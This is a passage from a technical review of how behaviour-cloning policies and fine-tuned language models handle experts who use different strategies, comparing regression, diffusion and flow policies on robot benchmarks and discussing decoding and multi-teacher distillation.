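This point moves in a straight line from the noise at *t* = 0 to the action at *t* = 1, with velocity *a* − *z*. The network *b* learns to predict the velocity from the point, the time and the observation, by minimising the average of

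‖*b*ₜ(*x*ₜ | *o*) − (*a* − *z*)‖².

To act, the policy draws new noise and follows the predicted velocities from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1 in small steps. Pan and colleagues used nine steps, as adding more made no difference. The result is always the same if the starting noise is fixed.

The training paths cross because some start from noise on one side and end at the action of a driver who went to the other. Where they cross, a model trained with squared error predicts their average velocity. As in diffusion, this average includes paths to both sides at first, but paths to only one side near the end.

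The action therefore depends on the number of steps. At *t* = 0, the point is pure noise and contains no information about the action, so the best predicted velocity is −0.2 − *z*. A single step would end at *z* + (−0.2 − *z*) = −0.2 whatever the noise, causing the same crash as ordinary regression. Starting from 0.5, a perfectly trained network ends at 0.10 after two steps, which still hits the obstacle, and at 0.97 after four, which passes safely on the right. Policies that generate an action in one or two steps need a training method designed for such large jumps.

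Pan and colleagues list π0, a 2024 robot model, among the flow policies used in industry. It is a *vision–language–action* model, which produces robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. Such a model starts with broad knowledge from pretraining on other data, but the flow that generates its actions still has to represent the different ways people demonstrated a task.

### What the original papers reported

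Each new method came with evidence that it handled several strategies better than the last, and much of this evidence was about success rates. Chi and colleagues compared several methods on Shafiullah and colleagues' block-pushing task and in a simulated kitchen. The kitchen data consists of 566 human demonstrations, each using four of seven objects in an order the person chose.

| Policy | Both blocks in squares | At least four kitchen objects used |
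|---|---|---|
| LSTM-GMM | 1% | 34% |
| Implicit Behavioral Cloning | 0% | 24% |
| Behavior Transformer | 71% | 44% |
| Diffusion Policy, convolutional network | 11% | 99% |
| Diffusion Policy, transformer | 94% | 96% |

Diffusion Policy's results on block pushing depended heavily on the type of network. The transformer version did best, but the convolutional version did far worse than the Behavior Transformer, even though both versions of Diffusion Policy used the same method to represent several modes.

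Success also doesn't show that a clone kept every strategy. Shafiullah and colleagues trained a squared-error clone in a driving simulator on 100 demonstrations, half turning left and half turning right. The clone reached the goal in 98% of runs and turned right every time, although we might have expected it to steer between the two routes and crash. A slight drift to the right may have brought it to positions where all the recorded drivers continued right, but the researchers did not test this.

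The Behavior Transformer also succeeded in 98% of runs, turning left in 34% and right in 64%. It therefore kept both routes, but not in the demonstrated proportions. It matched the proportions more closely in block pushing, where the demonstrator started with each block equally often. It reached the red block first in 54% of runs and the green block first in 46%.

In the kitchen environment, Shafiullah and colleagues measured the variety of task orders by their entropy. The entropy was 2.96 for the demonstrations, 2.47 for the Behavior Transformer and 2.41 for Implicit Behavioral Cloning. When they removed the clusters from the Behavior Transformer, it performed only parts of one fixed sequence in 100 runs. The clusters therefore seem to have preserved much of the variety, though some was still lost.

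The main evidence that Diffusion Policy can represent more than one strategy is a figure of a single situation. A simulated robot had to push a T-shaped block and could go around it on either side. Chi and colleagues ran each policy repeatedly from the same position, for 40 steps each time. Diffusion Policy went both ways about equally often and kept to one side within each run. LSTM-GMM and Implicit Behavioral Cloning mostly went to one side, while the Behavior Transformer failed to settle on either. This shows that Diffusion Policy can keep both strategies, but not how often it does so from other positions or in other tasks.

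Results on real robots strengthened the belief that the ability to represent multimodal actions mattered. Chi and colleagues described their demonstrations of turning over a mug as highly multimodal, because the operator sometimes grasped the mug and sometimes pushed it, and used several types of grasp. On this task, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 90% of 20 trials and LSTM-GMM in none. On a real version of the T-shaped block task, the success rates were 95% for Diffusion Policy, 20% for LSTM-GMM and 0% for Implicit Behavioral Cloning. Across 15 simulated and real tasks, Chi and colleagues reported that Diffusion Policy improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9%, and named its ability to represent multimodal actions as one of its key advantages.

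Their robomimic results allow a rough check of this explanation, since some of the data came from one operator and some from six. If the main benefit were handling several strategies, we might expect a larger gain with six operators. In the square-nut task, the convolutional Diffusion Policy raised average success by 20 points with one operator's data (from 73% to 93%) and by 23 points with six operators' data (from 59% to 82%). In the task where two arms hand over a hammer, the gain was 35 points with one operator and 26 with six. The advantage didn't depend on combining data from several people, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because one operator can also use several strategies.

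Other parts of the design could also have produced the gains. Diffusion Policy predicted sequences of actions, while LSTM-GMM and the Behavior Transformer predicted one action at a time. It also used position commands, while the older methods used velocity commands, because each method worked best that way. Chi and colleagues suspect that position commands make the different modes more pronounced, which would favour a policy that can represent them. But the methods differed in network, prediction length and command type as well as in how they represented actions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of keeping several strategies.

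## Do diffusion policies keep the strategies apart, and is that why they work?

A diffusion policy turns random noise into actions, so depending on the noise, it can steer the vehicle left on some approaches and right on others. Chi and colleagues gave this as one of the key reasons for their method's high success rates. Their explanation combines three claims: the policy can represent several strategies, it still produces them after training on real data, and producing them makes it succeed more often.

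Each of these claims needs separate evidence. A policy might be able to represent both ways around the obstacle but always go left after training. That policy would never crash, so losing a strategy needn't lower the success rate.

### Regression with the same network

Pan and colleagues took three networks designed for diffusion policies and trained each one both as a flow policy and as a regression policy, without changing the network. For the regression version, they set the noise input and the time to zero and trained the network to output the action directly. They did the same with π0, the large pretrained robot model.

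They compared the regression and flow versions on 28 benchmarks, including robomimic, the kitchen and the T-shaped block. With the best network for each method, regression reached at least 95% of the flow policy's success rate on most of them. The exceptions were tasks that needed high precision, such as the insertion in Tool-Hang. Averaged over the three networks, flow succeeded in 78% of Tool-Hang runs and regression in 58%.

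The results for π0 were also close. On the hardest of four groups of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark with written instructions, flow succeeded in 81.6% of runs and regression in 78.0%. On another group, regression did slightly better, with 97.2% against 95.8%.

Regression did well in this comparison when given a suitable network, which suggests that much of diffusion policies' advantage in earlier papers came from better networks and from predicting chunks of actions. But regression might also have done well because the policies had few distinct strategies to average.

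### One cluster where we might expect two

Pan and colleagues looked for multiple modes in their trained flow policies in three situations that seemed likely to have them: the T-shaped block in a symmetrical position, the start of the kitchen task, and the moment before the insertion in Tool-Hang, where demonstrators had paused for different lengths of time. They generated many actions from different noise in each situation, and the actions always formed a single cluster. With the T-shaped block, every path went to the same side.

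Chi and colleagues had shown a diffusion policy going around the same kind of block on both sides about equally often. Both results can be correct, since they come from different trained policies and Pan and colleagues used flow matching. But because the results differ, one picture of a policy using both sides doesn't show how policies usually behave.

Pan and colleagues then had the robot carry out the average of 64 sampled actions:

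| Task | One sampled action | Action from zero noise | Average of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 80% | 78% | 76% |

If a clone had kept the drivers' 60/40 split, steering by this average would almost always crash the vehicle. The mean of 64 steering values would usually be within about 0.25 of −0.2, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at any value between −0.5 and 0.5. The small losses in the table therefore suggest that the robot policies rarely had widely separated modes.

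The test is weaker for a choice that lasts only a moment. The robot averages 64 samples again at each prediction, so one average action might move it slightly to one side, after which all the samples agree. A policy could therefore have two modes at that moment and still finish the task with averaged actions.

The third test removed the human variation from the data. Pan and colleagues ran a trained flow policy from zero noise, so that it always did the same thing in the same situation, and used its runs as new Tool-Hang demonstrations. Flow policies trained on these demonstrations still succeeded more often than regression policies, at 72% against 64%.

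Pan and colleagues conclude that multiple modes can't explain the whole advantage. This conclusion follows, but the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variation in the human demonstrations, which includes pauses and errors as well as strategies, may explain much of the advantage. A policy produced the new demonstrations, so they may also differ from the human ones in other ways.

### How a policy can use two strategies without having two modes

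Pan and colleagues think the modes are missing because the data is sparse. Each observation consists of so many numbers that two demonstrations almost never contain the same observation. Suppose one driver starts a centimetre left of centre and passes an obstacle on the left, while another starts a centimetre right of centre and passes it on the right. A network can fit both drivers by changing its output sharply between the two positions. It then has one action for each position, but over many runs the car still passes the obstacle on both sides.

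This seems to happen in the kitchen task, where demonstrators used the objects in different orders. When Pan and colleagues ran each policy 1,000 times, the regression policy produced about as wide a range of orders as the flow policy.

Pan and colleagues tested whether flow policies are better at such sharp changes. They might be, because they compute each action in several steps, and Florence and colleagues had made a similar argument for energy models. Pan and colleagues measured how much each policy's output changed when the robot's situation changed slightly. Flow was less sensitive than regression on both tasks, scoring 0.45 against 0.90 on the T-shaped block, with positions given as numbers, and 1.41 against 1.71 on Tool-Hang. They also proved that when the actions form a single well-behaved cluster, extra steps can't make a flow policy arbitrarily more sensitive.

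### Two steps and no distribution

To find out what does help, Pan and colleagues built a policy that makes a guess and then corrects it. Its training loss for an observation *o* and a recorded action *a* is

‖π(*o*, 0, 0) − *a*‖² + ‖π(*o*, 0.9*a* + 0.1*z*, 0.9) − *a*‖²,

where *z* is random noise. The last input tells the network which step it is performing. The first term trains it to guess the action from the observation alone. The second trains it to recover the action from a slightly noisy copy.

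When the robot acts, the network first outputs an initial estimate of the action, *â*₀ = π(*o*, 0, 0). It then receives 0.9*â*₀ and outputs the final action. Neither step uses random noise, so the policy always gives the same action for the same observation.

On Tool-Hang, the two-step policy succeeded in 80% of runs, about the same as flow. Versions with only some of its parts did much worse:

- With noise in training but only one step, success was 54%.
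- With two steps but no noise, it was also 54%.
- With two steps and noise, but no training target for the first guess, it was 42%.

Pan and colleagues conclude that flow policies benefit from correcting their own output, provided that training supplies a target at every step and enough noise to prepare the network for imperfect guesses. All the methods had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, but when the researchers disturbed the robot so that it left the demonstrated path, the flow and two-step policies produced actions closer to those the experts took nearby. Pan and colleagues don't know why these two methods behave better when the robot leaves the path.

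The two-step policy shows that a policy doesn't need to learn the proportions of different actions to match flow on these tasks. But the two-step policy may still avoid averaging. At the obstacle, a perfectly trained first step would output −0.2, so the second step would receive −0.18. During training, the second step received values close to −0.9 for drivers who went left and +0.9 for those who went right. Since −0.18 is closer to −0.9 than to +0.9, the second step's best prediction is almost exactly −1, and the vehicle passes safely on the left.

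A real network might not do this, because −0.18 is far from every input it received in training. If it did, it would avoid the crash by keeping only one of the two strategies.

### How many choices do the standard tasks contain?

The benchmarks may have too few choices to show a benefit from keeping several strategies. Datres and colleagues estimated how many modes each dataset contains. For a sample of recorded situations, they found similar situations in other demonstrations and grouped the actions that followed, allowing for small differences between the situations. They counted a group as a mode if it had at least 2.5% of the probability.

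These are the average numbers of modes per situation, based on the next 10 or 30 actions:

| Dataset | Next 10 actions | Next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Block pushing | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

Datres and colleagues designed the tissue-grasping task to have two strategies, so the estimate of 2.27 is slightly too high. On artificial tasks with 2, 4 and 16 known routes, the estimates were nearly exact.

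A task can involve choices even if its average is close to 1. A run of 100 steps with two modes at five steps and one at every other step would average 1.05. Datres and colleagues suggest that the choices may be concentrated at the start and at a few branching points. Still, the estimates show that conflicting actions are rare in these datasets, so a policy that averages them may lose little.

In their own comparisons, neither regression nor a flow policy had a consistent advantage. After training, regression completed an average of 1.99 out of two goals in block pushing, while the flow policy completed 0.47. On the T-shaped block task, with positions given as numbers, the flow policy scored 0.83 out of 1 and regression scored 0.72. On LIBERO, the two succeeded in about 92% and 94% of runs.

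The standard benchmarks therefore can't show what happens when experts often use conflicting strategies. When Pan and colleagues illustrated the methods on data with two behaviours in the same state, the generative policy learned both and the regression policy produced something between the two.

### How to measure variety

To measure how varied a policy's behaviour is, D3IL, a 2024 benchmark of human demonstrations for tasks with several known solutions, uses *behaviour entropy*. We sort a policy's runs by strategy and calculate

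−Σ *pᵢ* log_K *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of runs that use strategy *i*, and *K* is the number of strategies. The result is 0 if the policy always uses one strategy and 1 if it uses all of them equally. A 60/40 split scores 0.97. This measure rewards balance, so a clone that went left half the time would score higher than the drivers it copied.

Behaviour entropy measured across different starting situations can be high even when the clone is deterministic. Suppose a clone always goes left when it starts slightly left of centre and right otherwise. Its entropy over many different starting positions is close to 1, but from any one position it is 0. *Conditional* behaviour entropy avoids this by calculating the entropy separately for each starting situation and averaging the results.

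In block pushing, for example, Datres and colleagues found that their deterministic regression policy had an entropy of 0.98 across runs, close to the maximum of 1 for two equally common behaviours. The flow policy had an entropy of 0.00 at the end of training, even though it could represent several actions for one observation.

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure for cases where a program will choose among several proposals. *Mode recall@N* is the average share of the demonstrators' behaviour that belongs to strategies found in *N* samples from the clone. If the clone goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, as the drivers do, its recall is 52% with one sample and 99.8% with ten. A clone that always goes left has a recall of 60% however many samples we draw.

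### Grasping tissue from either side

The tissue-grasping task gives a clearer test because averaging its two strategies causes failure. Datres and colleagues recorded demonstrations in which a surgical robot reached around a delicate area on either side. They then ran each policy 20 times on the real robot. The entropies below are for the choice of side from the same starting situation:

| Policy | Entropy | Successful runs |
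|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Flow | 1.00 | 19 of 20 |
| Latent variable, KL penalty | 0.88 | 17 of 20 |
| Latent variable, Sinkhorn matching | 0.00 | 17 of 20 |
| Latent variable, flow prior | 0.76 | 16 of 20 |
| Latent variable, MMD matching | 0.98 | 13 of 20 |

The regression policy averaged the two strategies and reached into the delicate area every time. Generative policies were supposed to prevent this failure, and the flow policy did in all but one run.

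But the Sinkhorn policy used only one side and still succeeded in 17 of 20 runs (85%). It did as well as one policy that kept both sides and better than two others. The flow policy succeeded in 19, but with only 20 runs each, that difference could easily be chance. The experiment shows that it helps not to average, but gives little evidence that using both sides raises the success rate.

Datres and colleagues say that a policy must cover the modes to succeed on their artificial tasks, where regression also failed in every run. That conclusion is too strong. Regression failed because it averaged the routes, and a policy that always followed one valid route would have succeeded, as the Sinkhorn policy usually did with tissue.

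Both sides of the tissue were also available in these tests. A policy with only one strategy could fail if something blocked that side.

### How much must a latent variable reveal?

Datres and colleagues calculated how much information a latent variable needs to record which strategy a demonstrator chose. For *K* strategies, it must carry at least

*H* − *h*(ρ) − ρ log(*K* − 1),

where *H* is the entropy of the demonstrators' choice, ρ is how often the policy reproduces the wrong strategy in training, and *h*(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). Here, entropy uses natural logarithms. With no errors and equally common strategies, the minimum is log *K*, which is 0.69 for two strategies and 2.77 for 16.

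The training penalty limits the information in the best policy's latent variable to *C*/β, where *C* is the reconstruction error of a policy that ignores its latent variable. Ignoring the variable incurs no penalty, so that policy's total loss is *C*. The best policy's total loss can't be higher, so β times its KL divergence can't exceed *C*. The KL divergence is at least as large as the information in the latent variable.

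For the drivers at the obstacle, accepting the wrong side in 10% of cases lowers the minimum from 0.67 to about 0.35. With *C* at 0.80, β can then be at most 0.80/0.35, or about 2.3, so ACT's usual setting of 10 is still too high. Datres and colleagues also expect that setting to produce a policy with one mode.

A β below the maximum doesn't guarantee success. On an artificial task with two routes, the maximum β was 1.25. The policy succeeded in 90% of runs with β at 0.1, but in 17% at 0.31 and in none at 0.62 or above. With four routes, the maximum was 0.365, yet raising β from 0.01 to 0.04 cut success from 94% to zero.

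The Sinkhorn and MMD methods in the tissue experiment use a weaker penalty, which compares the latent values of all demonstrations, taken as a group, with the distribution from which the policy will later draw. Left-hand and right-hand demonstrations can therefore keep separate latent values without being penalised.

This creates a different problem when the robot acts, because the policy may draw values the decoder never learned to use. With camera images of the T-shaped block, a Sinkhorn policy scored almost zero when it drew from a fixed bell curve, and 0.75 out of 1 when it learned which values to draw for each observation.

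### How sharply must noise separate the strategies?

Diffusion and flow policies are limited instead by how smoothly they turn noise into actions. Suppose the vehicle's policy turns one random number from a standard bell curve into a steering value. To match the drivers, it should go left for numbers below about 0.25 and right for numbers above. But a neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so numbers near 0.25 produce steering values between left and right, some of which steer the vehicle into the obstacle.

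Let *L* be the greatest factor by which the policy can stretch the distance between two noise values. Crossing the unsafe range from −0.5 to 0.5 then takes an interval of noise values at least 1/*L* wide. About 19% of the vehicle's approaches crash if *L* is 2, about 4% if *L* is 10, and about 0.4% if *L* is 100. A policy can therefore keep both strategies and rarely crash only if a small change in the noise can cause a large change in the action.

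Datres and colleagues prove that the number of modes with probability above τ is at most

1 + *c*(τ) *L*/Δ,

where Δ is the smallest distance between two modes and *c*(τ) depends only on τ. This limit is loose. With τ at 1%, *c* is about 545, so the formula allows 16 modes as soon as *L*/Δ reaches 0.028. Invalid actions between the modes are likely to be a problem long before that limit matters.

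They tested this by having policies plan a complete 60-step route from one image, with no chance to correct it along the way. One task had two routes, one had four, and two had 16. On the 16-route tasks, nearly all the generative policies covered almost all the routes, but only about a third to a half of their runs succeeded. On the tasks with two and four routes, most of these policies succeeded in about 90% of runs or more.

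Datres and colleagues took pairs of noise values that led a flow policy along different valid routes, and tested values between them. Almost none of these gave an invalid path when there were two or four routes, but about half did when there were 16. The measured values of *L*/Δ were lower with 16 routes, at 1.7 and 2.6, compared with 7.9 and 17.7 on the easier tasks.

These results fit the explanation, but the 16-route tasks may also have been harder in other ways. The results do show that a policy can represent nearly every strategy and still carry out many of them badly.

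### Strategies that fade during training

Even when the data is balanced and a policy can represent both strategies, ordinary training may leave it with only one. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started the T-shaped block facing exactly the wrong way, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well. They added a mirror image of each demonstration and put both versions in the same training batch.

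They trained ten diffusion policies with different random seeds and ran each one 50 times. On average, a policy took its more common direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten took the same direction every time. The more common direction varied between policies, so neither direction seems to have been easier to learn.

Diffusion itself can produce policies that turn the block in both directions. Zhang and colleagues calculated what a perfect network would do with the recorded actions, and found that it would turn the block each way about equally often. From 256 noise samples, the perfect network produced actions closest to 174 different demonstrations, while the trained policies produced actions closest to only 2.6 on average.

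At some point in denoising, small differences in the noisy action should start to push the result towards one direction or the other. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained policies' response at this point was only 5.6% as strong as a perfect network's. They argue that when the response is this weak, a slight bias in the network can send nearly all noise to the same side.

The policies used one strategy more and more as training continued. Datres and colleagues saw something similar in block pushing, where their flow policy also became worse at the task. Early in training, it had a behaviour entropy of 0.99 and completed 1.61 of two goals. By the end, its entropy was zero and it completed 0.47.

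To preserve the strategies, Zhang and colleagues changed how training pairs actions with noise. Ordinary training pairs them at random. Their method draws noise in the same way but assigns it so that the total distance between actions and noise in each batch is as small as possible. If a batch contains steering actions of −1 (left) and +1 (right) and noise values of −0.8 and 0.3, pairing −1 with −0.8 and +1 with 0.3 gives a total distance of 0.9, compared with 3.1 for the opposite pairing. Over many batches, low noise values tend to go with left turns and high ones with right turns, so the network has less to learn about separating the two.

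The table compares ordinary training with this method. For the T-shaped block, success means how much of the target the block covers.

| Task | Least-used strategy, ordinary | Least-used strategy, matched noise | Success, ordinary | Success, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
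| Place shoe (four strategies) | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate a QR code (four strategies) | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Real robot, fruit | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Real robot, can | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

Matching the noise made every policy more balanced but did not clearly make any of them more successful. The real-robot results come from one trained policy for each method and task, so their success rates are especially uncertain.

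Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower success on the four-strategy tasks mainly to the strategies their method restored. The one for rotating the QR code worked in only 40% of attempts. But excluding those attempts raises overall success only from 73.3% to about 77.5%, still well below the ordinary policy's 86.7%. Most of the remaining loss comes from another weak strategy, which the ordinary policy used in 6.7% of runs and the new policy in 26.7%. The ordinary policy's success rate was higher partly because it rarely used the weaker strategies.

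Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy with alternatives should cope better when an obstacle rules out its usual strategy. They tested only situations in which every strategy was possible, so their results don't show how large that benefit would be.

### Strategies missing from the recordings

A strategy can also be missing because the recordings contain only one action for each observation, even at a branching point where the demonstrator could have gone either way. Chew Chia and colleagues explain that if a diffusion policy fits such data perfectly, it returns the recorded action whatever noise it starts from.

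They tested this on an artificial task with four equally good groups of actions. Each dataset had 1,000 actions, spread over a different number of observations. A policy trained on one action for each of 1,000 observations chose only one group when tested on a training observation, giving a behaviour entropy of 0. A policy trained on 100 actions for each of 10 observations used all four groups equally, giving an entropy of 1. Drawing more samples from the first policy barely helped, because it almost always produced the same action.

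With 100,000 actions, however, a policy trained on one action per observation used all four groups as evenly as the other policies did. It had learned from nearby observations that several actions were possible, and no longer copied individual recordings. This supports Pan and colleagues' explanation for the single clusters in their robot policies.

Missing data can't explain the collapse that Zhang and colleagues found, because their recordings contained both directions from the same starting position. Random noise pairing doesn't always cause collapse, since Chew Chia and colleagues used ordinary diffusion training and kept all four groups. The flow policy for tissue grasping also used both sides equally. Missing data and random noise pairing seem to be separate causes, and it remains unclear when ordinary training preserves the strategies in the data.

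Chew Chia and colleagues propose recording several actions from the same situation. At random points in a demonstration, they ask the demonstrator to act again from the same state. They trained one policy on these repeated choices and another on ordinary recordings, and they show ten samples from each in one situation from a simulated truck-unloading task, where four grasps were possible. The policy trained on ordinary recordings approached the same grasp every time, while the other reached three of the four.

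Variety helped here because a search program could choose among the policy's proposals. With datasets of the same size, repeated recording substantially improved results when the program chose the best of several samples. It also improved *expert iteration*, which trains a policy further on better actions found by search. Chew Chia and colleagues report higher success for single runs as well, but their method also changes which situations appear in the training data, so greater variety may not be the only cause.

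Repeated recording is practical in simulation, where a program can restore the same state, and with planners that propose actions without moving anything. It is much harder when a person controls a real robot, because trying one grasp changes the scene for the next.

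## What does a language model learn from experts who answer differently?

A robot policy can't list every possible movement, so robotics researchers turned to methods such as diffusion. A language model has an easier task at each step because it chooses from a fixed list of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and gives each one a probability. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts these probabilities to minimise cross-entropy, which is lowest when they match the proportions in the data.

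The model reproduces the mix of the experts' answers instead of averaging them, whether the answers are words or numbers. If half the experts estimate 18 and half estimate 25, it writes 18 half the time and 25 the other half, and never writes the average, 21.5.

To get these numbers right, the model must base each token on the ones it has already produced. Suppose each digit is a separate token, with 1 or 2 as the first and 8 or 5 as the second. A model that learned the two splits separately would produce 15 or 28 half the time, although no expert gave either answer. A language model predicts the second digit given the first, so 1 leads to 8 and 2 leads to 5. Similarly, the clone at the three gates succeeded once it had a memory of which side it had taken.

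### How an opening commits the model to one approach

The first few words of an answer often reveal which expert's approach it follows. Suppose one expert, who solves problems with algebra, wrote 60% of the answers, and another, who draws up tables, wrote 40%. The algebra expert opens with "Let x be" in 80% of answers and the other expert does so in 10%. Once the model has written "Let x be", the probability that the text follows the algebra expert is

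0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.92.

A second, equally informative phrase raises this probability to 99%. The model need not do this calculation explicitly, but the calculation gives the token probabilities with the lowest loss. After a sentence or two, the model almost always continues in the same style.

Imitating experts who answer differently is harmless when they differ only in taste. When they know things that the model doesn't, it can fall into the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. For example, a doctor who has read a patient's file might write "since the patient is allergic to penicillin". A model trained on such answers may write the same words without having seen any file, then base the rest of its advice on the supposed allergy.

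### When it can still splice two approaches

A model that had learned the probabilities exactly would keep to one approach, as the clone with memory did at the gates. But most questions a language model receives are new, so it has to generalise from answers to other questions and can misjudge what belongs together.

A language model is most at risk of mixing two experts' approaches where both contain the same text. Suppose one programmer numbers the items in a list from 0 and another from 1, and both write the same line halfway through. If the model gives too little weight to the earlier line that set the numbering, it may start with one programmer's version and finish with the other's. The resulting program contains an error, although both experts' programs worked.

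A small chance of switching approach adds up over a long answer. If a model has a 1% chance of switching at each of 20 points, about 18% of its answers will contain at least one switch.

*Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) describes a method in which several language models build one chain of reasoning together, step by step. Using different models gave richer and more consistent reasoning than using several copies of one model.

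### Why the most common plan may never appear

*Greedy decoding* means always writing the most probable next token. It doesn't always produce the most common answer, because it compares tokens, not whole answers.

Suppose 40% of experts use plan A, which opens with token *a*. Another 30% use plan B and 30% use plan C, both of which open with token *b*. A model that has learned these proportions assigns a probability of 0.4 to *a* and 0.6 to *b*. Greedy decoding picks the more probable token, *b*, after which only plans B and C are possible. It therefore never produces plan A, the most common plan among the experts.

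Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. The next table compares the usual procedure, which applies the temperature to each token, with one that applies it to whole plans.

| Temperature | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan A, if applied to whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 35% | 35% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 49% | 49% | 90% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

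At the single obstacle, no temperature could make the less common side the more common one. Here, a temperature of 0.5 makes the most common plan the least common, because plans B and C share their first token. If plan C had a different first token from both A and B, greedy decoding would choose plan A. The outcome can therefore depend on wording that has nothing to do with how good the plans are.

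If only plan A works, the model succeeds in 40% of answers when it samples at temperature 1 and in none when it decodes greedily. A program could instead sample many complete answers and pick the most common plan, which would be A. But programs that take such votes often count final results rather than plans, so if plans B and C lead to the same wrong result, that result wins the vote by 60% to 40%.

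### What Meta learned from its annotators

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 models, says that even proficient annotators wrote very differently from one another. The fine-tuned chat model learned this variation, including the poorly written answers. Data from different annotation companies also led to models that performed markedly differently.

A model that matches its data will reproduce bad answers as well as good ones. If 5% of the example answers are careless, about 5% of its own will be too, unless something in the question shows when to expect a careless answer.

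Meta first set aside millions of examples from other sources and used fewer, better ones from its own annotators, which notably improved the results. It stopped collecting these examples at 27,540. When the team compared 180 human answers with the model's own, the model's were often just as good. Meta then put more of its annotators' effort into comparing pairs of answers, because it believed that people vary less when they judge answers than when they write them.

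*Llama 2* also argues that the writing ability of the best annotators limits what a fine-tuned model can do. The chess model that beat every player in its data shows that such a limit doesn't always hold, though chess moves are much easier to put to a vote than essays.

Meta's observations don't show how much of the trouble came from different styles. The annotation companies' writers may also have differed in skill, and Meta did not report a test that separated the two effects.

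### One teacher or several

Researchers can run more controlled tests when the experts are language models. A large model, the *teacher*, writes out its reasoning for many problems, and a smaller model, the *student*, is fine-tuned on that reasoning. Several teachers can answer the same problems, so researchers can compare training on one teacher with training on a mixture.

Three studies made this comparison and found little or no benefit from mixing: *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025); *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), a report on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters; and *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of ways to prepare such training data.

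| Study | Teachers | Students | Result of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, short solutions | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Worse than the better teacher alone, or about equal |
| Wu and colleagues, long solutions | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | No better than the better teacher alone |
| Chaabane and colleagues | Several, not named | Falcon-H1, 7 billion | Lower scores than the best teacher alone |
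| *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* | Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 41.97% on average, against 41.81% for one teacher |

Wu and colleagues tested the students on competition mathematics and measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers was correct. This measure should favour a student with several approaches, so the lack of any benefit is more surprising.

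The result in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* is best read as no effect from mixing two teachers' reasoning. The benchmark reports a small loss, but it measures that loss against a baseline of 42.80% whose text scores are the same as those of a student trained on answers without any reasoning. The student trained on one teacher's reasoning scored 41.81%. The untrained student scored 45.90% when asked to reason step by step, so training on reasoning from either one teacher or two did not help on average.

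Chaabane and colleagues suspect that the teachers' reasoning styles conflicted. Their student's output had higher entropy after training on a mixture, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Teachers do have recognisable styles. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) notes that GPT-OSS models write concisely, while DeepSeek-R1 generally gives more detail. Wu and colleagues could tell almost perfectly which of two teachers had written a solution, using only how training on it would change the student.

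A simpler explanation is that one teacher suited the student better. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), students learned more from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9% on code and 2.6% on mathematics, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself scored higher on average. Suppose a student scores 60% with one teacher and 56% with another. A half-and-half mixture might score 58% without any conflict, because half the data comes from the less suitable teacher. The mixture would have to score below 58% to show a conflict, and a comparison with only the best teacher can't establish whether it does.

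*The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) combines the two explanations. It argues that a mismatch between reasoning styles can disrupt learning and proposes adjusting each teacher's influence during training.

Some evidence suggests that conflict between teachers is not widespread. *Open-MOPD* (2026) compared three teachers, specialised in mathematics, code and following instructions, on answers written by a student. Each teacher gave a probability for every token, and disagreement was measured as the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability. For 80% of tokens the gap was below about 0.22, which means that the highest probability was at most about 1.25 times the lowest. Only 1% of tokens had a gap above 0.83, or a ratio of about 2.3.

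But a few tokens can determine an entire answer. In the example with plans A, B and C, the experts disagree only at one or two points and then follow their chosen plan. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, 1% is ten tokens, enough to switch the answer to a different plan. The three teachers also specialised in different subjects, so the experiment didn't test different ways to solve the same problem.

A student model can benefit from seeing several solutions to one problem even when having several teachers doesn't help. Chaabane and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 12 solutions per problem and found that 12 worked best, especially on hard problems. In *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, generating several lines of reasoning for each question raised the student's average score from 41.81% to 57.58%. More solutions also mean more training data, so variety may not be the only cause of these gains.

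None of these experiments used human professionals. In a controlled test, researchers could ask several doctors, for example, to answer the same questions in their own ways, then train a separate model on each doctor's answers and another on a mixture of the same total size. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the results for language-model teachers apply to people, whose methods may differ more than two models' writing styles do.

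### Do fine-tuned models match the proportions?

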